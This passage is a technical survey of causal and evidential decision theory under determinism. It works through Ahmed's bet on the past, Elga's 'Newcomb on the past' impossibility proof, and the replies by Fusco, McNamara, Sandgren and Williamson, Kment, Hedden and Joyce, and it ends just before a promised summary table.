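In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines how someone who denies the theory might defend herself to a colleague who has endorsed it and asks whether she accepts it. She answers, roughly, that she does, but that since she is denying it, it would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she would have been wrong either way. She can add that the colleague should be grateful to her, because if she had endorsed the theory, he would have been wrong too.

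High confidence in $D$ does not by itself justify endorsing it. Fusco points out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that the choice depends on how probable $D$ is on the supposition that the agent takes each option. If endorsing a physical theory meant raising one's hand faster than light, supposing that one did might well undermine the theory. But supposing that one raises a hand in the ordinary way shouldn't have that effect, and the agent is certain that she has no influence on the laws.

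An account like Dorr's, which keeps the laws and lets the microscopic past vary, gives the expected answer. On that account, $D$ has probability 0.9 whichever option she supposes, so

$$U(\text{endorse})=0.9,\qquad U(\text{deny})=0.1.$$

### Newcomb on the past

*Causal Decision Theory is False* (Ahmed 2010), an early draft of the 2014 paper, introduced the bet on the past through two characters, Billie and Suzie. Billie has a slip of paper in his pocket that states that the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, was in a state which, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. Suzie believes in determinism. She must either raise or lower her hand, and Billie will pay her as follows.

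| | The slip is true | The slip is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | \$10 | −\$1 |
| Lower her hand | \$1 | −\$10 |

Suzie loses a dollar if she raises her hand, because the slip is then false, and gains a dollar if she lowers it, because the slip is then true. A bookie who kept offering these terms could take any amount of money from people who raised their hands. Ahmed says everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred lowering, including causal decision theorists, who insisted that lowering was right by their theory too.

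But if causal decision theorists hold the past fixed, their theory implies that Suzie should raise her hand, because nothing she does now affects the state of the world on that ancient Christmas Day. Let $s$ be her probability that the slip is true. Raising her hand has an expected value of $10s-(1-s)=11s-1$, and lowering it has an expected value of $s-10(1-s)=11s-10$, so raising it is better by 9 for every value of $s$.

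This bet is closely related to the bet on the laws. In a world where Suzie raises her hand and wins \$10, the slip is true, so the ancient state and the actual laws together require her hand to go down. Her hand can go up only if something breaks those laws. Ahmed concludes that raising her hand amounts to betting a dollar at ten to one that the laws will be violated, which Suzie is certain will not happen.

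Ahmed gives a version with chancy laws to answer the objection that determinism leaves Suzie with no free choice, so a theory of choice need not advise her. Suppose an ancient condition $Q$ has a probability of 20% if she raises her hand and 80% if she lowers it. Raising pays \$3 if $Q$ held and costs \$1 if it did not, while lowering pays \$1 if $Q$ held and costs \$3 if it did not. On average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents ($0.2\times3-0.8\times1$) and people who lower them gain 20 cents ($0.8\times1-0.2\times3$). The causal decision theorist still raises her hand, because raising pays \$2 more than lowering whether or not $Q$ held.

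Schwarz is not convinced that people are judging the right bet. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a post about Ahmed's later book, he objects to Ahmed's first, informal description of the slip, which says that the past *causes* Suzie to lower her hand. She can make that statement false by raising her hand, so its truth is under her control, and causal decision theory recommends lowering her hand.

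The phrase "actual laws" causes a different problem, which Schwarz illustrates with a bet that everything is just as it actually is. On one reading this is trivially true, so betting on it seems sensible. But suppose someone who bets on it asks what would have happened if she had bet against it. Her bet would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems that she would have won. The claim has changed its meaning between these two judgments, so the example hardly refutes causal decision theory. Schwarz thinks that readers of Ahmed's case may switch meanings in the same way.

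It also matters how Billie finds out who has won. If he looks at Suzie's hand and infers the past from it, her payment depends on her hand and not on the ancient past, so any causal decision theorist would lower the hand.

Elga's version, which he calls "Newcomb on the past", avoids these difficulties. It uses the same agent, options and probabilities as the bet on the laws. Let $R$ be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with $D$, entails that she now raises her hand. $R$ is only about the world in 1900, so it can be true even if $D$ is false and her hand stays down. The agent cares a great deal about $R$ being true, which is worth $M$ to her, and slightly prefers to leave her hand down, which is worth $T$, so the case needs no bookie.

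| | $R$ true | $R$ false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand ("one box") | $M$ | 0 |
| Leave it down ("two boxes") | $M+T$ | $T$ |

If $M$ is a million and $T$ a thousand, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with $R$ corresponding to the million dollars being in the opaque box. The usual causal argument for taking both boxes applies unchanged, because the agent has no influence over $R$ and leaving her hand down is better by $T$ whether or not $R$ holds. An account that holds the past fixed gives the same result.

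An account that keeps the laws does not. Suppose again that $D$ has probability 0.9 whichever option she supposes. If $D$ is true and she raises her hand, $R$ must be true, so on the supposition that she raises it, $R$ has a probability of at least 0.9. If $D$ is true and she leaves her hand down, $R$ must be false, so on that supposition $R$ has a probability of at most 0.1. Therefore

$$U(\text{raise})\ge 0.9M,\qquad U(\text{leave down})\le 0.1M+T.$$

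Raising her hand is better whenever $0.8M>T$, or equivalently $M>1.25T$. If $M$ is 1,000,000 and $T$ is 1,000, raising it scores at least 900,000 and leaving it down scores at most 101,000. The agent takes one box, although she is certain that she has no causal influence on the world of 1900.

Philosophers agree less about this case than about the bet on the laws. Elga thinks anyone who sympathises with causal decision theory is under pressure to take both boxes. Schwarz has no strong intuition but leans the same way, because the state of the world in 1900 is in effect a prediction of what the agent will do. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, agrees with Ahmed about the original bet and compares the causal decision theorist's choice there to betting that one is not taking that very bet. McNamara also agrees with Ahmed, and thinks betting on the past differs in important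 ways from Newcomb's problem.

Ahmed gives two reasons why his case is a stronger objection than Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. First, many people are happy to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he found nobody who wanted Suzie to raise her hand. Second, only an eccentric would believe that an infallible predictor had put money in a box for her, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

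### Elga's proof

Earlier arguments addressed versions of causal decision theory more or less one at a time, so its supporters could hope for a version that endorses $D$ and takes both boxes. Elga shows that no theory in a very large family does both.

He calls these theories suppositional. Like the two standard theories, each of them scores an option $A$ by its expected utility on the supposition that the agent takes it:

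$$U(A)=\sum_w P_A(w)\,v(w)$$

Here $v(w)$ is the value of the possible world $w$, and $P_A$ is the result of applying the theory's supposition function to the agent's probabilities $P$ when she supposes that she takes act $A$. Elga requires only that $P_A$ obey the ordinary rules of probability and that $P_A(A)=1$, which means that $A$ is certain on the supposition that she takes it. Evidential decision theory is suppositional, and so are versions of causal decision theory that use the probabilities of counterfactuals, whether those counterfactuals hold fixed the past or the laws. Theories that average over hypotheses about causal dependence are also suppositional, provided that they use the same supposition function for every decision.

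The two cases differ only in what the agent values, so $P$ is the same in both. She must therefore be unsure or mistaken about her own values in at least one of them. Elga suggests either accepting that rational people can be in that position or assigning her probabilities only to possibilities described too coarsely to include her values.

If $D$ and $R$ are both true, she raises her hand. If $D$ is true and $R$ is false, she leaves it down, because under deterministic laws a raised hand would have followed from the state of the world in 1900. Both rules hold in every possible world, so two entries in the following table must be zero. The letters stand for the probabilities the theory assigns to the other combinations.

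| | $R$ and $D$ | $R$, not $D$ | $D$, not $R$ | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | $a$ | $b$ | 0 | $c$ |
| Supposing she leaves it down | 0 | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ |

Each row adds up to 1, and none of the letters can be negative. The proof then goes as follows.

1. In the bet on the laws, raising her hand pays 1 if $D$ is true, so it scores $a$. Leaving it down pays 1 if $D$ is false, so it scores $d+f$. If she should endorse $D$, then $d+f<a$.
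2. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand scores $M(a+b)$. Leaving it down scores $Md+T(d+e+f)$, which is $Md+T$ because the row adds up to 1. If she should take both boxes, then $M(a+b)<Md+T$.
3. Rearranging this gives $a+b-d<T/M$. She should take both boxes for all positive values of $M$ and $T$, and we can make $T/M$ as small as we like. So $a+b-d$ cannot be positive, which means that $a+b\le d$.
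4. Therefore $a\le d-b$. Combining this with step 1 gives $d+f<d-b$, and so $b+f<0$.
5. But $b$ and $f$ are probabilities, so their sum cannot be negative.

Step 3 relies on the instruction to take both boxes however large $M$ is. A theory could satisfy both verdicts if it only had to handle the standard prizes, where $T/M$ is 0.001. But Step 2 would then give $a-(d+f)<0.001-b-f$, so endorsing $D$ could beat denying it only by less than 0.001, which is a very small margin for an agent who is 90% sure of $D$.

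The following example shows where the two accounts of counterfactuals fail. As before, $D$ has probability 0.9. The agent gives probability 0.5 to $D$ being true and her hand going up. When $D$ is false, $R$ is equally likely to be true or false, and both accounts leave $R$ and $D$ unchanged.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ | $f$ | Endorses $D$ ($d+f<a$) | Always takes both boxes ($a+b\le d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
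| Keep the past | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.05 | no: 0.6 > 0.5 | yes: 0.55 = 0.55 |
| Keep the laws | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | yes: 0.1 < 0.9 | no: 0.95 > 0.05 |

Fusco identifies two assumptions that the proof needs. The probabilities in the table must come from the same $P$ in both decisions, and the two zeros must stay zero when the agent supposes an act. Each assumption is the starting point for a reply to Elga.

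Elga also proves a result that does not involve payoffs. Causal decision theorists often say that we should compare options while holding fixed our opinions about whatever we cannot influence. In a suppositional theory, that means $P_A(X)=P(X)$ for every option $A$ whenever the agent is certain that she has no influence on $X$. Elga shows that if $D$ is more likely than not, no supposition function can satisfy this condition for both $R$ and $D$.

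Suppose that one could. Since supposing either option leaves the probability of $R$ alone, $a+b=P(R)=d$. Since it also leaves the probability of $D$ alone, $a=P(D)=e$. Substituting these values into $d+e+f=1$ gives

$$(a+b)+a+f=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(D)=a=\frac{1-b-f}{2}\le\frac12.$$

The case where $P(D)$ is 0.9 shows why this happens. If $D$ stays at 0.9 under both suppositions, $R$ has a probability of at least 0.9 supposing a raised hand and at most 0.1 supposing a lowered hand, so its probability cannot be the same in both cases. When $P(D)$ is 0.5 or less, the worlds where $D$ is false can have enough probability for $R$ to be equally likely in both cases.

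The café argument concerned the past and the laws themselves. Elga's result shows that the agent cannot even hold her *opinions* about both fixed as she considers her options, unless she thinks the laws are at least as likely to be false as true.

### Betting on the laws and the past together

So far, keeping the laws has given a bad result only for people who think the agent should take both boxes. But *Decision-making under determinism* describes a mirror image of the bet on the laws. Suppose God has told the agent that $R$ is true. She can affirm $R$ by raising her hand or deny it by leaving her hand down, and she wants to speak the truth. If she keeps the laws, in every world where $D$ is true, $R$ would have been false if she had left her hand down, so denying it would have been right. Denying $R$ therefore scores at least 0.9, however strong her evidence that $R$ is true.

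Kment constructs a similar case with Suzie's payoffs. The bet is on whether the actual state of the world yesterday, together with whatever the laws are, requires the agent to leave her arm down. If she holds the laws fixed, she will raise her arm and is certain to lose. This bet depends on the word "actual", so Schwarz's doubts about the original version apply here too.

Schwarz's hardest case concerns both the laws and the past, and it causes trouble for evidential decision theory too. Suppose the agent has strong independent evidence for both $D$ and $R$, and both are true. She accepts the conjunction "$D$ and $R$" by raising her hand and rejects it by leaving her hand down. As before, she gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. Schwarz thinks that intuitively she should accept the conjunction, since her evidence supports it.

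But the conjunction entails that she raises her hand. If we suppose that she leaves it down, the conjunction must be false, and she is right to reject it. In Elga's table, rejecting scores $d+e+f=1$. Accepting scores $a$, which is below 1 unless she is certain of the conjunction on the supposition that she raises her hand. So rejecting scores higher, whether the supposition keeps the past, keeps the laws or uses ordinary conditional probability.

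Evidential decision theory could endorse $D$ in the original bet because leaving her hand down was consistent with $D$. If her choice gives her no evidence about $D$, then $D$ has a probability of 0.9 conditional on either option. But leaving her hand down is inconsistent with "$D$ and $R$", so the conjunction has probability zero conditional on that option. Suppose she gives the conjunction a probability of 0.8 and raising her hand a probability of 0.85. Conditional on raising her hand, the conjunction has a probability of $0.8/0.85$, or about 0.94. Accepting therefore scores 0.94 and rejecting scores 1, so an evidential decision theorist rejects a claim she considers 80% likely to be true.

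An evidential decision theorist might defend this choice by pointing out that everyone who rejects the conjunction is right, while some people who accept it are wrong. Ahmed appealed to the same kind of record when he argued that Suzie should lower her hand. The agent also cannot be 80% confident of the conjunction without being at least 80% confident that she will raise her hand. If she becomes sure that she will follow the theory and leave it down, she must stop believing the conjunction, so rejecting it is no longer a bet against her own opinion. But this defence requires her to give up well-supported beliefs about physics or the distant past because of a decision about her hand.

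If accepting is the right choice, rejecting must score less than 1. A theory could give it a lower score only by giving some weight to an outcome in which $D$ and $R$ are both true and her hand stays down, so that she is wrong. No possible world contains that outcome, so Schwarz turned to the proposals based on Savage and Skyrms, even though they have trouble with contradictory outcomes.

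## Attempts to reconcile causal decision theory with determinism

Elga's proof rests on three assumptions, and each reply gives up at least one of them. The first is that the agent should endorse $D$ in the bet on the laws and take both boxes in Newcomb on the past. The second is that she uses the same probabilities and the same rule for supposing acts in both decisions. The third is that impossible combinations, such as her hand staying down when $D$ and $R$ are both true, keep a probability of zero when she supposes an act.

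The replies are easiest to compare on a single agent. She has the probabilities used earlier:

| What is the case | Probability |
|---|---|
| $D$ and $R$ are true and her hand goes up | 0.5 |
| $D$ is true, $R$ is false and her hand stays down | 0.4 |
| $D$ is false | 0.1 |

If $D$ is false, nothing determines what she does. $R$ is then as likely to be true as false, and she is equally likely to raise her hand or leave it down whether or not $R$ is true. The prizes in Newcomb on the past are $M$ = 1,000,000 and $T$ = 1,000.

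### Giving weight to combinations that cannot occur

Schwarz's bet on "$D$ and $R$" seemed to need an outcome in which both are true and the agent's hand stays down. Savage's theory, in which an option is a function $f$ from states $s$ to outcomes, can provide one. It scores the option by

$$U(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

The probabilities of the states are the same whichever option she considers. So in the bet on the laws, endorsing $D$ scores 0.9 and denying it scores 0.1. In Newcomb on the past, $R$ has a probability of 0.55, so raising her hand scores 550,000 and leaving it down scores 551,000. She therefore endorses $D$ and leaves her hand down, which is the equivalent of taking both boxes. Elga proved that a suppositional theory that keeps the zeros cannot recommend both choices.

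The problem is that more than nine tenths of the 551,000 comes from a prize that nobody could collect by leaving her hand down. The function for that option assigns $M+T$ to the state in which $D$ and $R$ are both true. That state has a probability of 0.5, so it contributes 500,500. But $D$ and $R$ together entail that her hand goes up, so the function pairs the act with a state that rules it out.

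She could avoid writing down the impossible pair by using coarser states. If the only states are "$D$" and "not $D$" in one decision and "$R$" and "not $R$" in the other, each state is compatible with both acts. But she still assumes that neither the probability of $D$ nor that of $R$ depends on what she does. Elga's second result shows that no assignment of probabilities to possible worlds allows this when $D$ is more likely than not.

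Williamson and Sandgren agree with Schwarz that Savage's theory does not help by itself, and they try to explain what the impossible pair means. In law-abiding causal decision theory, they adopt a semantics from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, on which the nearest world where something happens may be an impossible one. If the agent had left her hand down, the past would have been the same, $D$ would still have been true, and her hand would have been down anyway. Her expected utility is

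$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,u(o_{A,K}),$$

where each $K$ is a dependency hypothesis, Lewis's term for a full account of how the things she cares about depend on her acts, and $o_{A,K}$ is the outcome of $A$ if $K$ is true. For the bet on the laws, the hypotheses are just $D$ and not-$D$, so the scores are again 0.9 and 0.1. Since the past stays fixed too, she also takes both boxes in Newcomb on the past, by 551,000 to 550,000.

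If anything could happen in an impossible world, every counterfactual would be in doubt. Williamson and Sandgren therefore count a world as less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains. In Nolan's example, a world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer to ours than a world where every sentence is true. Under this requirement, in the nearest world where the agent does not endorse $D$, she simply fails to endorse a true theory and loses the bet. Otherwise, the nearest such world might be one where she both endorses $D$ and doesn't, and she would win there too.

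This also answers Schwarz's question about how to value a contradictory outcome, at least in simple cases. The agent considers only whether she is right or wrong in that world. This answer is less satisfying for someone who, like the agent in the café, cares about the laws and the past for their own sake. She can have everything she wants in an impossible world, and it is not clear why that should count in favour of an act.

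Williamson and Sandgren also offer a solution that avoids impossible worlds. They suggest that the bet is on whether the *actual* world obeys $D$, where "the actual world" refers to our world even when we discuss others. If $D$ is true and the agent had acted differently, she would have been in a world that violates $D$, but our world would still have obeyed it. So she would have been wrong to deny that the actual world obeys $D$, and she should endorse it. This solution requires a theory of probability that can assign 0.9 to a claim that is either true in every world or false in every world.

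Someone might insist that the bet is on plain $D$. Williamson and Sandgren reply that the bet is then not a proper decision problem, because which dependency hypothesis is true must not depend on what the agent does. Suppose that $D$ is true and the agent endorses it. On Lewis's account, she would have been right whether she endorsed $D$ or denied it. But if she had denied $D$, $D$ would have been false, and in that world it may no longer be true that she would have been right to endorse it. Williamson and Sandgren can use this requirement to exclude the bet, though only after rewording has failed to give the answer they want.

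In Ahmed's original bet, law-abiding causal decision theory holds the slip in Billie's pocket fixed, so it recommends that Suzie raise her hand, even though she is certain to lose a dollar by doing so. Williamson and Sandgren reject that advice, and they combine the theory with their earlier rule, selective causal decision theory, to prevent it.

### Letting the two decisions differ

Fusco questions whether the agent assigns the same probabilities in both choices. Fusco treats the laws of nature as a perfect predictor. The agent is sure that some laws govern the world, and she considers $D$ the most likely candidate. She does not know what $D$ predicts about her hand, because the prediction depends on the initial conditions in more detail than she can grasp. So as she becomes more confident that she will raise her hand, she also becomes more confident that $R$ is true, even though she has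 no influence on $R$.

Causal decision theorists know this effect from a case by Gibbard and Harper called Death in Damascus. A traveller can go to Damascus or Aleppo. Weeks in advance, Death has written the name of one city in an appointment book, and he is almost never wrong about where to find people. If the traveller leans towards Aleppo, he should think Death probably wrote Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. If he then leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. Skyrms developed a theory of such deliberation, in which the agent keeps revising the probabilities of his acts, and with them the probabilities of the states, until he acts.

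Elga gives the agent the same probabilities when she first faces each decision. But the prizes differ, and learning about them gives her evidence about what she is likely to do. Her probability for $R$ falls if she expects to leave her hand down in Newcomb on the past, and rises if she expects to endorse $D$ in the bet on the laws. By the time she acts, the letters in Elga's inequalities no longer stand for the same numbers in both decisions. Fusco accepts that this makes a person's beliefs depend on what she stands to gain, which philosophers in the tradition of David Hume usually deny, but she considers the exception modest.

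The reply shows that Elga's algebra does not settle the matter, but on the familiar accounts of counterfactuals the shift in probabilities is not enough by itself. If the agent holds the past fixed, denying $D$ is better by 0.1 whatever she expects to do. If she holds the laws fixed, raising her hand is better in Newcomb on the past whatever she expects to do. Elga's result also applies to her initial probabilities. If she supposes acts by the same rule in both decisions and gives impossible combinations no weight, there are prizes for which she will not initially favour the causal theorist's answer in both. To reach both answers, her deliberation would have to do more than strengthen her initial inclinations.

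McNamara lets the rule for supposing an act change with the context, an idea that comes from ordinary counterfactuals. "If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" sounds true when the topic is modern weapons, and "he would have used catapults" sounds true when the topic is Caesar. McNamara represents the topic by a question, and each possible answer is a set of worlds. When we suppose that something different had happened, we must stay among the worlds that give the same answer.

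The question used in a decision must meet three conditions. The agent's act must not causally influence the answer, every answer must be compatible with every option, and any answer together with any option must determine the outcome. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether $D$ is true. The agent therefore keeps $D$ fixed, and endorsing it wins by 0.9 to 0.1.

Newcomb on the past raises two questions that meet the conditions. One is whether $R$ is true. If she keeps that fixed, she takes both boxes. The other has the three answers in this table:

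| | $D$ is true | $R$ is true but not $D$ | neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $M$ | $M$ | 0 |
| Leave it down | $T$ | $M+T$ | $T$ |

The column for $D$ has only one prize for each act because, if $D$ is true, $R$ is true exactly when she raises her hand. With this question, raising her hand scores 950,000 and leaving it down scores 51,000.

She cannot hold both answers fixed, because "$D$ and $R$" excludes leaving her hand down. McNamara instead uses the most detailed question that is coarser than both. Here the only such question is the trivial one, which distinguishes nothing, so every similarity ordering of worlds is allowed. Under his method of assigning probabilities to counterfactuals, the probability of "if I did $A$, $o$ would result" then equals the conditional probability of $o$ given $A$. Causal decision theory therefore gives the same advice as evidential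 decision theory. Her probability for $R$ is about 0.955 given a raised hand and 0.056 given a lowered one, so raising her hand scores about 955,000 and leaving it down about 57,000.

So she takes one box, although on McNamara's theory she should take two in the ordinary Newcomb problem. He thinks the only suitable question in the ordinary problem is how much money is in the opaque box. Asking whether the predictor was right would favour one-boxing, but the answer depends causally on her act, because she can make the prediction wrong by acting differently. The truth of $D$ does not depend causally on her act, so the two cases do differ. It is less clear why two conflicting questions should cancel out completely instead of leaving the agent with two conflicting answers. McNamara has some sympathy for that alternative, but he rejects it because he has a firm intuition about Ahmed's bet.

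### Leaving out what the laws exclude

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) presented selective causal decision theory, the rule mentioned above. It begins with Simone, who is 99% sure of a claim about the past. She can bet on the claim, winning a car worth \$10,000 if it is true and losing \$10 if it is false. But she knows that the claim and the laws together imply that she does not bet. Ordinary causal decision theory values the bet at $0.99\times10{,}000-0.01\times10$, or \$9,899.90. Yet if she bets and the laws hold, the claim is false and she loses \$10.

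"If I bet, I would win a car" may well be true, but Sandgren and Williamson consider it irrelevant, since only a violation of the laws could make her bet a winning one. Their rule has three steps. First, the agent identifies every pair of an act and a dependency hypothesis that would involve a violation of the laws. Then, for each act $A$, she sets aside the hypotheses that are paired with it in this way and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Finally, she calculates expected utility as usual. If $E_A$ is the claim that one of the excluded hypotheses is true, the formula is

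$$U_R(A)=\sum_K P(K\mid\text{not }E_A)\,u(o_{A,K}).$$

Simone's bet now scores −10, and refusing it scores 0. In Ahmed's bet, Suzie is certain of determinism. The only outcomes that count under the rule are therefore losing a dollar if she raises her hand and gaining a dollar if she lowers it, so the rule recommends lowering it.

Elga's agent is only 90% sure of $D$, so the rule must specify how confident she has to be before she drops a pair. Sandgren and Williamson leave this open. If she must be certain, she drops no pairs in Newcomb on the past, and she takes both boxes because doing so scores 551,000 against 550,000 for taking one. If 90% is enough, raising her hand scores $M$ and leaving it down scores $T$, so she takes one box. A threshold below certainty is awkward because a tiny change in confidence that crosses it can change an option's score by nearly a million. Requiring certainty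 creates a similar jump between near-certainty and certainty, though Sandgren and Williamson can reply that this is the difference between an unlikely prize and an impossible one.

The rule does not help in the bet on the laws if the agent must be certain before she drops a pair. Since $D$ may be false, she could deny it and be right without breaking any law. She therefore drops no pair, and on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, denying $D$ still comes out ahead, 0.6 to 0.5. As Kment notes, Sandgren and Williamson accept that this bet needs a separate repair, which is why they turned to impossible worlds and to the actual world.

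Kment has a case that he thinks defeats even the combined theory. A coin was tossed yesterday with a 60% chance of tails, and the agent is certain of determinism. If she raises her arm, she wins a dollar if the coin landed heads or if the past and the actual laws determined that she would leave her arm down. If she leaves it down, she wins if the coin landed tails and the past and the actual laws determined that she would leave it down. She knows that she can lawfully win or lose with either act, so Kment concludes that the rule excludes nothing. If $q$ is her probability that she was determined to leave her arm down, raising it scores $0.6q+0.4$ and leaving it down scores $0.6q$. But if she does raise it, she was not determined to leave it down, so she wins only if the coin landed heads. Her real chances of winning seem to be 40% if she raises her arm and 60% if she leaves it down.

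The rule may also fail to do what causal decision theorists most want. Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that it handles Ahmed's counterexamples well and lets agents deliberate under determinism, but doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose, for example, that the agent is certain the laws guarantee a correct prediction. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then break a law, and so would taking one box and finding nothing. If she excludes both outcomes, taking one box scores 1,000,000 and taking two scores 1,000, so the rule recommends taking one.

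Ahmed has argued that the problem extends to fallible predictors. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is, in effect, a 99% chance of one who is certain to be right and a 1% chance of one who is certain to be wrong. If an agent treats those two possibilities as her states, she excludes outcomes that are usually considered and always takes one box. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the predictor is certain to be right" is not a dependency hypothesis, since it does not specify how much money each act would bring. Their reply blocks the general argument, but not the case where the laws guarantee that the prediction is correct.

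### Assuming that each act is possible

Kment gives a more unified rule, which he presents as an alternative to causal decision theory. He starts from a principle he calls Fixity: if an agent is certain of a fact that her decision does not causally affect, she should remain certain of it whichever option she supposes she takes. He counts both the past and the laws of nature among these facts.

Kment then imagines a better-informed version of the agent who knows every unaffected fact, and argues that the agent should defer to this version. If those facts leave an option possible, the better-informed agent can work out its outcome, and the value of that outcome is what Kment calls the option's real value. If the facts exclude the option, no possible world combines it with them, so it has no real value. Lewis would have the better-informed agent consider the nearest world where some of the facts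 are different, but Kment thinks this amounts to wishful thinking. He argues that the ordinary agent should instead assess each option on the assumption that it has a real value.

Let $C_A$ be the claim that $A$ is compatible with all the unaffected facts. Kment scores $A$ by its expected real value conditional on $C_A$. If $D$ is true and her hand goes up, those facts exclude leaving it down, and vice versa. If $D$ is false, both options are possible. So the probability that she can raise her hand is $0.5+0.1=0.6$, and the probability that she can leave it down is $0.4+0.1=0.5$. In the bet on the laws,

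$$U(\text{endorse})=\frac{0.5}{0.6}\approx0.83,\qquad U(\text{deny})=\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.2.$$

In Newcomb on the past,

$$U(\text{raise})=\frac{0.55}{0.6}M\approx917{,}000,\qquad U(\text{leave down})=\frac{0.05}{0.5}M+T=101{,}000.$$

She endorses $D$ and takes one box. In effect, the rule is a mixture of the two standard theories. If $\mathrm{Det}_A$ is the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether she does $A$, then

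$$U(A)=P(\mathrm{Det}_A\mid C_A)\,EU_e(A\mid\mathrm{Det}_A)+P(\text{not }\mathrm{Det}_A\mid C_A)\,EU_c(A\mid\text{not }\mathrm{Det}_A).$$

She judges the act by its evidential expected utility in cases where it is determined and by its causal expected utility in cases where it is not.

Kment does not always tell a believer in $D$ to endorse it. He describes three blackboards, exactly one of which carries a true message.

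| Message | Probability |
|---|---|
| $D$ is true, and the past determines that she denies it | 0.6 |
| $D$ is true, and the past determines that she endorses it | 0.1 |
| $D$ is false, and nothing determines what she does | 0.3 |

She is 70% sure of $D$. But she can endorse it only if one of the last two messages is true, so endorsing scores $0.1/0.4$, or a quarter. She can deny it only if the first or last message is true, so denying scores $0.3/0.9$, or a third. Kment finds denial plausible on reflection.

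The reverse case is harder for the rule. Suppose that Elga's agent is certain that she will endorse $D$ if it is true. Endorsing it then scores 0.9. But she can deny it only if it is false, so denying it scores 1. If an agent becomes sure that she will follow the rule's advice to endorse $D$, the advice therefore changes to denying it.

Kment's treatment of Newcomb's problem will also trouble causal decision theorists. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and the million is as likely to be there as not. If past facts give the agent a 99.99% chance of doing a particular thing but do not determine it, one-boxing scores 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If she becomes certain that they do determine it, the scores change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising, because the relevant probabilities are conditional on the option being possible, and they jump too. This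 explains the discontinuity, but it does not make it easier to believe that a two-boxer should become a one-boxer on learning that her chance of acting as she does was 100% and not 99.99%.

### Following counterfactuals without causation

Brian Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, agrees that an agent should ask what would happen if she took each option, but denies that she should care about what her act would cause. Even without determinism, an act can cause something that would have happened anyway. In an example from Kment, the world will improve tomorrow if either the agent or Mary presses her button today, and only the first press has any effect. The agent knows that Mary will press hers this evening. If the agent presses first, she causes the improvement, but it would have happened without her, so she has no reason to press if she cares only that the world improves.

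Hedden also has a deterministic objection to causal decision theory, which McNamara discusses in a modified form. An agent who is certain of determinism must take one of two bets on the claim that the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that she takes the safe bet. The safe bet pays \$1 if the claim is true and costs \$10 if it is false, while the risky bet pays \$10 if true and costs \$1 if false. If she has no causal influence on the past or the laws, the risky bet seems better either way. But it can never win, because taking it makes the claim false. McNamara doubts that any version of causal decision theory recommends the risky bet, though he grants that some may recommend neither bet. Considering what would be true if she took the risky bet shows that she would lose \$1.

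The result in Elga's two cases depends on which account of counterfactuals one adds to the theory. With Lewis's, the agent denies $D$ by 0.6 to 0.5 and takes both boxes. With Dorr's, she endorses $D$ by 0.9 to 0.1 and takes one box, by 950,000 to 51,000. The theory itself does not preserve both verdicts, but it makes one-boxing on the past easier to defend. The defense requires only that the world of 1900 would have been different had she chosen otherwise, not that she causes anything in 1900.

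### Denying that the agent has a choice

James Joyce defends causal decision theory by questioning whether such bets are real decisions. In a 2016 remark that Sandgren and Williamson quote, he says that an agent whose states each entail a single act "is engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". She can try to find out which state she is in, but given any state, she has nothing left to choose. According to McNamara, Joyce adds that in a genuine Newcomb problem, the agent believes she has the power to make the prediction wrong, even if she is certain she won't. In Newcomb on the past, if $D$ is true, she could make the "prediction" wrong only by breaking the laws.

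On this view, someone who believes in determinism can still make choices. In deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, she can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave both options open. The difficulty arises only when she cares about facts that settle what she will do. J. H. Sobel held the stricter view that an agent cannot consistently think both acts are open if one is predetermined. Sandgren and Williamson object that this would rule out every choice in a deterministic world.

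Joyce, whose view is milder, still has to explain why caring about the past should take away an agent's choice. The agent does not know what she is determined to do, and she can deliberate about it as she would about whether to take an umbrella. Sandgren and Williamson also describe a case where each state excludes just one of three acts and Joyce's view seems to leave out useful advice.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
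|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | 10 | – |

The first entry was 100 before the agent excluded it. However confident she is of State 1, she would be foolish to choose Act 1 for the 100, since Act 1 can bring her only 0, while Acts 2 and 3 would each bring her 10. A theory that counts the 100 therefore gives bad advice. One cannot dismiss the case by saying she has no decision to make, because she plainly has a choice in every state.

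As Kment reports Joyce's view, an agent who is unsure of determinism should consider only the possibility that the deterministic theory is false, because she has a choice only if it is false. In Newcomb on the past, this gives 500,000 for raising her hand and 501,000 for leaving it down, so she takes both boxes. But if she reasons in the same way about the bet on the laws, she assumes that $D$ is false, which gives 1 for denying $D$ and 0 for affirming it, so she denies it. Kment changes the prizes to make the result look worse. A bet on determinism now pays \$1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. A bet on indeterminism costs \$1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays \$1 if it is false. On Joyce's advice, someone who is nearly certain of determinism would bet on indeterminism to win a dollar.

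The table lists the advice to the agent that follows from each reply. The last column covers Schwarz's bet on "$D$ and $R$", a conjunction to which the agent again assigns probability 0.8.

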